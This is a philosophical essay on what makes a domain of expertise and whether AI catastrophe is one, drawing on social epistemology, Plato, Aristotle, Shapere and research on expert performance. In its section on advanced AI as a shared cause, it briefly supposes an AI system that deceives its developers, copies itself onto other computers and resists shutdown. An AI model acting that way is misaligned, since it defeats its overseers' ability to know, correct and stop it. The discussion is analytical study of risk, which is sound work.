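# What makes a domain of expertise, and whether AI catastrophe is one

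## What it means to be an expert in a domain

An expert knows more, or can do more, than most people in a particular area. Doctors, tax lawyers, bridge engineers and chess grandmasters are the usual examples. The philosophers who study expertise mostly work in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people gain knowledge from one another. They have long asked what makes someone an expert, and how a person without training can tell a real expert from a fraud. They generally agree that expertise has limits, and Grundmann notes in *Experts* that nobody can be an expert on everything. The area within those limits is usually called a domain. Most definitions take the form "S is an expert in domain D", where D is whatever completes the phrase "an expert in ...".

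Philosophers have written far less about what makes something a domain of expertise than about what makes someone an expert. This matters little for cardiology or Portuguese, since everyone has a rough idea of what these cover. It matters more for AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome in which AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on the scale of millions of deaths. People disagree about who the experts on AI catastrophe are, and about whether there is anything for them to be experts in.

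### The main definitions

Much of the recent literature responds to two linked definitions that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman offered in 2018. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* sets out and criticises both. On Goldman's capacity definition, S is an expert in D if and only if S can help other people, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out tasks in D that they could not manage on their own. On his truth-linked definition, which covers the beliefs an expert needs in order to give this help, S has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about propositions pertaining to D than most people do. The domain determines which problems count under the first definition and which propositions count under the second.

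The requirement that experts have fewer false beliefs than other people soon drew the objection that people who work on hard questions make mistakes about them, while people who never think about those questions make none. Croce, following David Coady and Oliver Scholz, gives the example of a herbalist who suspends judgment on everything to do with conventional medical trials. The herbalist has fewer false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug than the oncologists testing it, but anyone who wanted to know about the drug would ask the oncologists.

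Croce argues that having many true beliefs is not enough for expertise either. He imagines Denny, a ski instructor with an exceptional memory, who memorizes 10,000 physiology exam questions and their answers so that his brother can cheat. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has helped someone with a problem in the field, but he is not a physiologist. On Croce's view, he lacks understanding, a grasp of how the truths of the field connect and which of them matter.

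On Croce's own, research-oriented definition, S is an expert in D if and only if S has the capacity to contribute to the epistemic progress of D by offering true answers to its disputed questions. This requires a better understanding of D than most people have, together with traits such as curiosity, thoroughness and perseverance. A reclusive chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anyone is therefore an expert, while a grandmother who can tell her grandson roughly how fish breathe is not, even though she has helped him with a problem he could not solve alone. The change also restricts what counts as a domain, which must now be able to make progress, with open questions and some way of answering them.

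Grundmann thinks this definition excludes some experts and includes some non-experts. An expert on the origin and quality of wine need not advance any science, while mathematicians have advanced biology and economics without being experts in either. He prefers to define experts as those who have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and are therefore sufficiently competent in the domain.

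A person who only wants to know whom to believe doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) offers a definition meant to be neutral, on which experts in a domain of inquiry have far greater capacities or far more evidence than non-experts, and so are significantly more reliable at answering questions in that domain. Levy accepts that this may leave out some kinds of expertise, but replies that people don't have to defer to those kinds to have justified beliefs.

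A simple measure of reliability is the share of the domain's questions that a person answers correctly. For forecasts, the equivalent is how close the person's stated probabilities come to what happens. The share is taken over all the questions, including those the person doesn't answer, so the herbalist gains nothing by having no opinion. Someone who answers only two questions out of a hundred, both correctly, scores 2 percent.

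All these definitions concern people who make judgments. *What is an expert?*, an earlier philosophical article, distinguishes this epistemic expertise, the capacity to justify a range of propositions in a domain, from performative expertise, the capacity to perform a skill well by the standards of a practice. It treats the two as logically distinct, so a person can have either without the other. Judging whether an AI catastrophe is likely requires epistemic expertise, but some of the people who speak about it earned their standing through performative expertise, such as by building AI systems or breaking into them for a living.

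### What the domain does in these definitions

A cardiologist is an expert, by every definition above, on whether an irregular heartbeat needs treatment. If the domain is all of medicine, her status is less clear. She still knows much more than most people about kidneys and skin, and she could help a layperson with a fair range of medical problems, which is all that Goldman's capacity definition requires. But she is unlikely to settle any open question in dermatology, and a patient with a suspicious mole should see somebody else. If the domain is hospital budgets, she is probably not an expert at all, unless she has also run a department. Her knowledge is the same in all three cases, but the domain determines which questions count, so her measured reliability will vary with how someone groups them.

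If a definition compares experts with "most people", the standard it sets depends on how well most people do, which differs from one set of questions to another. Hardly anyone has a view about which patients should have a catheter ablation, a procedure that scars heart tissue to correct its rhythm, so a medical student who has read one chapter on it is ahead of nearly everybody. Most adults know a great deal about their native language, so an expert in English has to know far more. The standard also depends on who is present. A cardiologist is the expert on medicine among her neighbours, but only the expert on hearts at a meeting of hospital consultants. For this reason, Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, treats "expert" and "layperson" as a contrasting pair, since nobody fully understands either term without knowing who the other refers to. The comparison also changes with time. Grundmann counts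 Ptolemy as an expert astronomer in his own day, though a modern pupil knows things about the solar system that he did not.

Accounts of expertise differ on how far other people should defer to an expert in a domain D. Grundmann holds that treating someone as an authority on D means accepting any of her judgments in D, regardless of one's own reasons. Jennifer Lackey, as Grundmann acknowledges, instead regards experts as advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence to be weighed with the rest. On both views, experts get this special treatment only for their judgments within D. Everyone has to treat some people this way because, as Levy points out, nobody has time to master more than a very small number of domains.

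Drawing a domain's boundaries badly can mislead the people who rely on its experts. Levy's *No Trespassing!* gives the example of a scientist who can reliably assess claims about the evolution of viruses but typically lacks the competence to assess whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. If the domain is defined as "the pandemic" rather than virology, a layperson who defers to this scientist will also defer on economics and ethics, with no warning that those questions call for different expertise.

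### Better than most, and good enough to rely on

Expertise can be comparative, which means someone does better than most people in a domain, or absolute, which means they do well enough that others can rely on them. Goldman requires both, and admits that the minimum for absolute expertise is hard to state. Coady would drop the minimum and count people as experts in a domain if they are significantly better informed about it than most of their community, however little they know by some ideal standard.

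Croce illustrates the disagreement with Emma, who belongs to a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick with spiritual powers. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook, knows more medicine than anyone around her, and can correct some of their errors. This makes her an expert on Coady's account but not on Goldman's. Croce agrees with Coady here, but only on the assumption that the function of experts is to help laypeople, which he later rejects. Grundmann defends the minimum requirement. He argues that without it, the most competent member of a very incompetent population could be wrong more often than right and still be an expert, and nobody would have good reason to defer to them.

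Which of the two standards matters depends on the listener's options. If Emma's neighbours must choose between her advice and the healer's, hers only needs to be better. If they could also wait, or send for a doctor, they need to know how good her advice is in its own right. The difference is easy to miss when an event has no precedent and every available adviser may be poor. A group that forecasts such an event better than another has comparative expertise, but its forecasts may still be too inaccurate to act on.

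The absolute standard also allows for a domain without experts. Grundmann argues that Franz Gall, the phrenologist who claimed to judge personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way. Yet phrenology had a subject, questions, practitioners and a method that people taught and learned, so it seems to have been a domain even though nobody could get the answers right.

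A modern historian might know all about phrenology. Goldman called knowledge of a field's literature "weak expertise", and Grundmann prefers to treat it as expertise in a different and very specific domain. Similarly, a scholar who has read every published argument about AI catastrophe is an expert on those arguments, but it remains to be seen whether this makes the scholar any better at judging whether the catastrophe will happen.

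Being called an expert doesn't prove much either. Quast describes a board game night where the host is left with the last stack of quiz cards, and his friends announce that he is "our expert for ornithology this evening". He has a set of questions and a role, but he may know little about birds. Whether AI catastrophe is a domain is likewise a separate question from whether anyone is an expert in it. It could be a domain in which nobody is reliable, or it could fail to be a domain even though many people are experts in parts of it.

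### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

One difficulty is that the studies measure different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The panel judged that if AI developers, companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 percent probability of reaching that level within five years. The same paper cites forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. The two figures do not conflict, because a market crash that killed nobody could meet the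 panel's definition of catastrophe. People who are good at forecasting one of these outcomes may not be good at forecasting the other.

The same looseness affects well-known researchers' estimates of "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. It also warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that many people give a figure without specifying a period. Some of the spread may therefore come from the wording. If Yampolskiy and Bengio mean the same event and period, they cannot both be close to the right probability, even if both know much more than the public.

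The other difficulty is that assessing these risks takes knowledge from several fields. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated five risks most severe: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Predicting whether AI systems will acquire a given capability takes knowledge of machine learning. Security specialists know more about whether an attacker could use that capability against a power grid, and economists and political scientists know more about whether rival companies and governments will hold back. Setting the threshold also requires ethical judgment, because someone has to decide which losses are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that their scale may be uneven, and that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

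A person can be highly accomplished in one of these fields and a beginner in another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The respondents who knew least about those concepts were also the least worried. Learning about AI safety may correct a mistake, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it, and a correlation in a survey cannot show which. Either way, whose opinion counts as expert depends on the choice of domain. The unworried respondents count as experts if the domain is machine learning, but many of them are closer to laypeople if it is AI safety.

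Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have given four main accounts of what sets the boundary of a domain. In the first, a domain is a subject matter, such as the heart, and ends where that subject ends. In the second, it is a trained skill or method, and extends as far as the training improves performance. In the third, it belongs to a community of specialists, who determine what falls within their competence by teaching and assessing one another. In the fourth, it is just a set of questions, possibly a very narrow one. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) defines a field this way.

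## Domains as subject matters

On the oldest account, an expertise is knowledge of a particular thing, and kinds of expertise differ because they are about different things. Medicine is about health and navigation is about steering ships, so a doctor's authority doesn't extend to steering. This fits how people usually complete the phrase "an expert in ...", which is by naming a subject. It also implies that a domain's boundary is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on who trained with whom or what universities call their departments.

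### Ion and the charioteer

Plato's *Ion*, a short dialogue from the early fourth century BC, tests this idea on Ion, a rhapsode who seems to know a great deal. Rhapsodes recited epic poetry professionally and explained it to their audiences. Ion has just won first prize at a festival, and he claims to speak about Homer better than anyone who has ever lived. He makes no such claim about other poets, and he dozes off when people discuss them, waking when somebody mentions Homer.

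Socrates finds it suspicious that Ion can judge Homer but not Hesiod, since the two poets mostly write about the same things, such as war, the gods and how people treat one another. When several people discuss which foods are wholesome, a doctor can tell both who is talking sense and who is talking nonsense. If Ion judged Homer from knowledge, he should be able to judge Hesiod too. Socrates adds that nobody can judge the strengths and faults of one painter's work yet have nothing to say about any other painter. The argument sets a minimum size for a domain, because competence in one part of a subject should carry over to the rest. A skill that covers only part of a subject is probably something other than knowledge, and Socrates suggests that Ion's comes from divine inspiration.

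Socrates then turns to the content of the poems. Ion says he speaks well about everything in Homer, so Socrates has him recite the lines in which Nestor tells his son how to take the turning post in a chariot race. Ion agrees that a charioteer would judge this advice better than a rhapsode. He also agrees that a doctor should judge the passage where a wounded man is given wine with grated goat's cheese, and a fisherman the lines about a lead weight sinking through the water. Socrates adds that a seer should judge the passages about omens. His argument relies on a premise about how crafts differ (the Greek *technē* covers arts, trades and sciences) and runs as follows.

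1. Two crafts are different when one is knowledge of one kind of thing and the other is knowledge of another kind.
2. So what a person knows by one craft, nobody can know by a different craft.
3. The rhapsode's craft is different from the charioteer's, the doctor's, the fisherman's and the seer's.
4. So a rhapsode, as a rhapsode, cannot know whether Homer is right about chariots, medicine, fishing or omens.

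Socrates asks which passages are left. Ion's best suggestion is that he knows what a man or a woman, a slave or a ruler, should say. Socrates replies that a pilot knows better than Ion what the master of a ship should say in a storm, and a cowherd knows better what will calm angry cows. Ion still insists that he knows what a general should say to his troops, and ends up claiming to be the best general in Greece. Socrates asks why no city has hired him, given that Athens has often chosen foreign generals. He then offers Ion the choice between being dishonest and being divinely inspired, and Ion chooses inspired.

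The second step doesn't follow from the first. Two bodies of knowledge can differ while sharing some of their contents. A pharmacist and a doctor, for example, can both know that a certain dose would kill a patient. Socrates supports the step by pointing out that he and Ion both know by arithmetic that a hand has five fingers. This shows that people with the same craft can know the same things, but not that people with different crafts never do. Socrates can still say that the charioteer is the better judge of Nestor's advice, because that is plausible without the second step. But he can no longer guarantee that every question belongs to exactly one craft, so he can't guarantee that nothing remains for Ion.

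### Whether a whole can be a subject of its own

Ion could reply that Homer's poems form a whole, and that a person might understand the whole without mastering everything mentioned in it, but he never quite says this. A charioteer can say whether Nestor's advice is sound, but not why Homer gives it to Nestor, or why a chariot race comes so near the end of a poem about a war. The doctor, the fisherman and the seer couldn't explain this either, even by combining what they know.

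The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) considers a grander version, in which poets lack technical knowledge but understand human affairs in general, such as how lives tend to go and how virtue is related to happiness. The article points out that in the *Republic*, Socrates in effect lets the poets claim this sort of knowledge and then argues that they got it wrong. This objection differs from the one in the *Ion* because it grants that the poets have a subject to be right or wrong about, but denies that they are right. Socrates also needs a whole of this kind in his first argument in the *Ion*, where he gets Ion to agree that there is a single art of poetry.

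A reasonable test for a domain is whether there are questions about the whole that specialists in the parts could not answer by pooling what they know. A ship passes because the people who built the engine and the hull may understand their own work perfectly, but a naval architect still has to work out where the engine should sit so that the ship stays upright. The contents of a kitchen drawer fail because once somebody has identified the keys, the stamps and the old medicines, there is nothing more to know about the drawer. When a domain passes, its experts have authority only on the further questions. Naval architects are not experts on fuel pumps just because they understand ships, and Ion was wrong to claim that knowing the poem made him an expert on the chariots and medicine in it.

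Someone who claims to be an expert on AI catastrophe is in much the same position as Ion, since specialists in machine learning, security and virology are better judges of the separate parts. But none of these specialists studies how the different routes to catastrophe depend on one another, so that subject is left over.

Suppose there are five routes to AI catastrophe, and specialists correctly put the chance of each at 2 percent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If all five happen together or not at all, it is 2 percent. If no two can happen together, it is 10 percent. Every specialist could be right about their own route without knowing which total is correct. Judging precautions can also take knowledge of more than one route, because blocking one may open another. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations,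 for example, might keep it away from terrorists but make it easier for those organisations to seize power. AI catastrophe therefore has some subject matter of its own, though much less than the name suggests, and a person could know all of it without knowing enough about viruses to assess a route that involves them.

### One science, one genus

Aristotle, Plato's student, used subject matter to organise knowledge into sciences. In *Posterior Analytics*, he holds that each science has a single genus as its domain, meaning a kind of thing together with the properties it has by its nature. Arithmetic is about numbers, for example, and geometry is about magnitudes such as lines. Two sciences differ when their basic truths have no common source and neither set derives from the other. Cohen (2008), in his course notes *Posterior Analytics*, points out that on Aristotle's view the sciences are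 independent, with no master science above them.

Aristotle analyses a proof into a conclusion, axioms, and the kind of thing whose properties it establishes. Different sciences may share axioms, but the terms that link the axioms to the conclusion must come from the same kind as the conclusion. So nobody can prove a truth of geometry by arithmetic. A geometer also cannot prove that the straight line is the most beautiful line, because lines are not beautiful simply by being lines. Aristotle makes an exception when one science falls under another, so students of optics can use theorems from geometry, and students of harmony can use theorems from arithmetic.

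Aristotle also lets arithmetic apply to magnitudes when the magnitudes are numbers, and later mathematicians extended this much further. In 1637 Descartes showed how to describe curves by equations, and people have used algebra to prove geometrical truths ever since. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers, depends on the theory of elliptic curves. The boundary between two subjects can therefore move when somebody finds a connection between them.

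Aristotle reports that mathematicians used to prove the same theorem separately for numbers, lines, solids and times, because they had no single name for all four. The theorem is that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* is to *c* as *b* is to *d*. For example, 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6, so 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6. Mathematicians later found one proof that covered all four, so the four had something in common before anyone had a word for it. People can also have a word for a group of things that turn out to have little in common.

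"AI catastrophe" may be a term of that sort, because it names an outcome that many different causes could produce. A war that killed millions because an automated system misread a radar signal would count, and so would a plague started by someone who had used a chatbot to design a virus. Both would involve AI and a death toll, but their causes would have very little in common. Under Aristotle's rule, they would belong to different sciences unless someone found a general explanation that covered both.

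But Aristotle's rule is strict, and he designed it for proofs. His model of a science reflects the mathematics taught in Plato's Academy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle and Mathematics*. People who forecast events or diagnose illnesses use whatever evidence they can find, and a doctor who reads a chemical test is still practicing medicine. It can also make sense to name a domain after an outcome. Cancers have many causes, but they all involve cells that multiply without control, so what an oncologist learns from one cancer often helps with another.

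### Advanced AI as a shared cause

Perhaps a common cause unifies the domain instead. Poisons kill in many ways, yet toxicology is clearly a single subject. AI catastrophe could likewise be a single subject, the study of the worst harms that advanced AI systems can cause.

Having AI as a shared cause unites these catastrophes as a subject matter to the extent that facts about the AI systems explain the harm. If a system deceived its developers, copied itself onto other computers and resisted every attempt to shut it down, most of what one would need to know would be about the system, such as how its training shaped its behaviour and whether anyone could have detected the deception. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a virus, facts about the chatbot explain less of the harm. The number of deaths will also depend on the terrorist's laboratory skills, how the virus spreads and how quickly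 hospitals respond, all of which would matter just as much if the terrorist had learned from a textbook. The risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel rated most severe include both dangerous capabilities, which are properties of AI systems, and competition between states, which has a long history without AI. The shared cause therefore unites the catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control more than it unites AI catastrophe as a whole.

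Knowing how to build something is also different from knowing what people will do with it. Encyclopedia.com's article *Expertise* describes the 1954 security clearance hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He had later advised the US government against an early plan for a hydrogen bomb. Roger Robb, the opposing lawyer, got him to agree that he was not an expert in war, then asked whether he had overstepped his role as a scientist by advising on military strategy. Robb compared him to John Ericsson, saying that designing the warship *Monitor* did not qualify Ericsson in naval strategy.

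Robb wanted to discredit Oppenheimer, but he had a point, even if physics and strategy were less separate than he made them sound. Whether the bomb was worth pursuing depended partly on whether anyone could build it, and Oppenheimer knew more about that than the generals did. AI developers can likewise say a good deal about what their systems might do, but they have less claim to know how armies, rival companies or frightened governments would react.

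### Subject matter as a partition

In work published in 1988, the philosopher David Lewis gave an exact definition of subject matter. He treated a subject matter as a partition, a division of all the ways the world could be into cells that don't overlap. Two possibilities belong in the same cell if they are exactly alike as far as the subject is concerned. A statement is wholly about the subject if its truth never varies within a cell.

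Two coins can land in four ways: HH, HT, TH and TT, with the first coin written first. Three subjects divide these possibilities differently.

| Subject | Cells |
|---|---|
| How the first coin landed | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |
| How many coins landed heads | {HH}, {HT, TH}, {TT} |
| Whether the coins match | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} |

"At least one coin landed heads" is wholly about how many coins landed heads, because it is true throughout the first two cells of that subject's row and false in the third. It is not wholly about the first coin, because TH and TT share a cell in the top row, but the statement is true in TH and false in TT. One subject includes another when its cells subdivide the other's. The subject of how both coins landed has four cells of one possibility each, so it includes all three.

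Stephen Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) loosens the definition by letting cells overlap, and ties what a sentence is about to the different ways it could be true or false. Overlapping cells suit inexact subjects, such as roughly how many stars there are. A universe with 1,050 stars may have roughly as many as one with 1,000 and roughly as many as one with 1,100, even if those two don't have roughly the same number as each other.

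The definition is precise, but it excludes almost nothing. All 15 ways to partition the four possibilities count as subject matters. The first coin could stand for whether it rains in Lisbon tomorrow, and the second for whether Norway has an even number of goats. The top row of the table would then be tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, which people study, and the bottom row would be whether the two answers match, which nobody studies. Yet both rows have two cells with two possibilities in each, and swapping HT and TT turns one into the other. So the structure of a partition can't show that one subject is natural and the other arbitrary. Telling them apart takes other information, such as what causes what, or whether success on some questions is a sign of success on others, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman would have called a matter of projectibility.

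AI catastrophe passes this test trivially. The futures that contain one form one cell, all other futures form a second, and the two cells together are a subject matter. It is tiny by Lewis's measure, much smaller than the future of AI, which distinguishes between futures in far more detail. But a forecaster may need to know about machine learning, virology and politics to predict which cell the real future will fall into. Socrates assumed that what a line is about determines who should judge it, which works well enough for Nestor's advice but badly for forecasts. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather in Lisbon is about Lisbon, but forecasters make it by studying air pressure over the Atlantic.

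### Shapere's conditions for a scientific domain

In *Scientific Theories and Their Domains* (1974), the American philosopher of science Dudley Shapere wanted to explain why scientists come to treat a body of information as a single thing to investigate. On his account, the information has to meet four conditions.

The items in a domain must be related in a way that gives scientists a reason to group them. Rain in Lisbon and goats in Norway are not related in this way, so they don't form a domain. Sparks from rubbed glass, currents from batteries and shocks from electric fish once looked like separate phenomena. By 1833 Michael Faraday had gathered evidence that they produced the same effects, which gave scientists good reason to study them together.

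The items taken together must also pose a problem. The periodic table is one of Shapere's cases. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight in 1869, similar properties recurred at intervals, and chemists wanted to know why. The entries in a telephone directory are related too, but they don't raise a question like this. The problem must be important, which rules out puzzles that nobody has reason to pursue.

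Finally, science must be ready to deal with the problem. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever discover the chemical composition of the stars. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify elements from the light they give off, and astronomers soon used this method to work out what stars are made of. Readiness depends on what scientists have already established. This fits Shapere's wider view, as Abímbólá summarises it, that scientists build on what they have learned, and that established theories guide new ones and limit what it is reasonable to conjecture. Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull later proposed an account of scientific fields that combines a central problem with techniques and other elements.

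A domain can begin without a theory. Wilkins (2011), in *Domains and theories in science*, argues that if a theory defined every domain, no new domain could arise from ignorance. He suggests that mineralogy and biological classification began without a theory. A domain may even begin as a social convention, as he thinks medieval herbalism did, and become more natural as people refine it through experience. The lack of a general theory of AI catastrophe therefore doesn't rule it out as a domain. Wilkins also warns against assuming that the present divisions between disciplines match divisions in nature.

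AI catastrophe easily meets two of Shapere's conditions. It is important, and there is a problem to solve, since well-informed researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. The relation between the items of information is weaker. No such catastrophe has happened, so the available information consists of tests on existing AI systems, accidents with other technologies, the history of arms races and many arguments. These items are connected because each might help someone predict the same outcome, which is a much looser connection than the one Faraday found.

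Whether science is ready depends on the problem. Researchers can run repeatable tests of whether an existing AI system will deceive a user in a staged task. They can't yet test how a much more capable system would behave if it had a real chance of taking control, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. There is no agreed method for calculating the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century. Seismologists can't predict when the next large earthquake will strike, but they can use the record of past earthquakes to estimate how often a fault produces one. No similar record exists for AI catastrophe. On Shapere's account, some problems within AI catastrophe already belong to scientific domains, but estimating its overall likelihood probably doesn't yet.

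If science had to be ready before something counted as a domain, as Shapere's last condition requires, phrenology would never have been one, and a domain in which nobody can be an expert would be almost impossible by definition. Shapere was writing about scientific research, where it makes sense to ask whether a problem is worth taking up now. For expertise in the wider sense, it is better to treat readiness as evidence about whether a domain has any experts yet.

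## Domains as trained skills and methods

Psychologists who study expertise usually start from performance rather than subject matter. They measure how well people do a task, then change the task and see who is still good at it. This suggests that a domain could also be defined as the range of tasks on which a trained skill improves performance. By this definition, a task that the skill doesn't help with is outside the domain, even if the subject is the same.

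Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, takes a domain to be roughly the set of situations that can arise when people follow the rules of an activity. The domain of chess, for example, is the set of positions that players can reach by legal moves, which is much smaller than the set of all possible arrangements of pieces on the board. Kilov mostly narrows this further, to the positions that matter in realistic play, so an expert doesn't have to be good at bizarre ones.

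### Real and random chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do. But masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, and weaker players could not. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated his test with a master, a strong amateur (rated "Class A") and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds, then tried to set up the same position from memory on an empty board. Chase and Simon took some positions from published games between advanced players and made the others by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares.

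The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

| Position | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner from real middle-game positions, but had no advantage on random boards. Chase and Simon concluded that his short-term memory held about five items, no more than anyone else's, but that in a real position each item could be a familiar group of four or five pieces, which they called a chunk. Random boards contain few familiar groups. The master also complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable". When Chase and Simon tested him on nine more positions, all from master games, he placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly, up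 from 62 percent.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that used random boards and found that the strongest group of players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's, which had only three players and a handful of random boards and could easily have missed a small effect. A player rated 400 points higher than another, enough to score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only one more from random positions. Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that some familiar groups of pieces turn up on random boards by chance, and that masters recognise more of them because they know more.

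The same thing happens outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviewed studies that gave programmers shuffled lines of code, musicians shuffled notes, and so on. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish stronger results.

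These experiments measure memory, which is only part of playing chess well. But they suggest that an expert's advantage shrinks gradually as a task becomes less familiar. If a domain ends where skill stops transferring, its boundary will usually be blurred, and someone has to decide how much of the advantage must disappear before a task falls outside it.

### Brittle expertise

Kilov argues that expertise is often brittle, a term programmers use for software that works reliably until its surroundings change slightly. Air traffic controllers keep track of many aircraft, but in a 1960 study they were no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colours. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a virtual reality simulator of keyhole surgery, but their previous experience on that simulator did. Professional baseball players who regularly hit balls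 travelling at more than 153 kilometres per hour could not hit the pitches of the softball champion Jenny Finch, who throws a larger ball at about 110 kilometres per hour.

Small changes can also hurt experts within their own activity. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players' performance fell more than novices' did. In another study, expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced a rule they knew. The accounting study is stronger evidence for Kilov, because the bridge experts had more skill to lose and may still have played better than the novices after the change.

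Familiar solutions can also stop experts from looking for better ones. Researchers gave chess players four problems that the same checkmate pattern solved, followed by a fifth that also had a better solution. The experts used the familiar pattern again and missed the better solution, though almost all of them found it when they saw the fifth problem on its own.

Kilov concludes that people can stop being experts without getting any worse. He imagines a chess player who has built her game around one opening. If someone discovers an effective reply and it becomes widely known, she may stop being an expert, even though neither the rules of chess nor her abilities have changed.

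Kilov doesn't claim that all skills are this narrow. Someone who reads mostly philosophy can read novels almost as well, though perhaps not physics papers. He suspects that skills become more specialised as tasks become more demanding. He also grants that real bridge players never face arbitrary rule changes.

Skill in a domain may also partly reflect general ability. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found in *Checking the academic selection argument* that chess players outperform non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. Chess may have trained those skills, or people who already had them may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. If the second explanation is right, being good at chess is weak evidence of being good at other difficult things, even though no skill has transferred.

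### Which tasks people can become skilled at

Practice hardly improves performance on some tasks. The psychologist James Shanteau noticed that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts, partly because they had studied different professions. In *Competence in experts* (Shanteau 1992), he argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the person's knowledge, traits and ways of making decisions. He found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and chess masters, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. He also listed the features of tasks that tend to accompany good and poor performance.

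| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing to judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
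| Objective analysis available | Only subjective analysis |
| The problem divides into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

A task doesn't need every feature in the left-hand column. Weather forecasters do well, for example, although the weather keeps changing. The features also tend to occur together, so comparing professions can't show how much each one matters.

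The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later reduced the list to two conditions. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein 2009) they agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected to what happens next. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

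Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers identified the cues by asking about particular cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, a trader with a feeling about a share price probably has no such cues to recognise, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already have changed.

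Regularity doesn't require certainty. Poker players can learn which bets are favourable even though good bets often lose. But frequent feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. These results gave him good reason to feel confident, which illustrates why Kahneman and Klein think confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

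They also claim that long-term political forecasting has almost no regularities to learn. Their evidence is a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. This shows that the specialists' training added little, so it is evidence that nobody had comparative expertise. It is weaker evidence that nobody could make useful forecasts, because both groups could have done better than chance.

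### Fractionated expertise

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their jobs and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is typical. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced.

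On this account, a job title therefore doesn't define a domain. Auditors, for example, may be experts at some of their tasks but not others.

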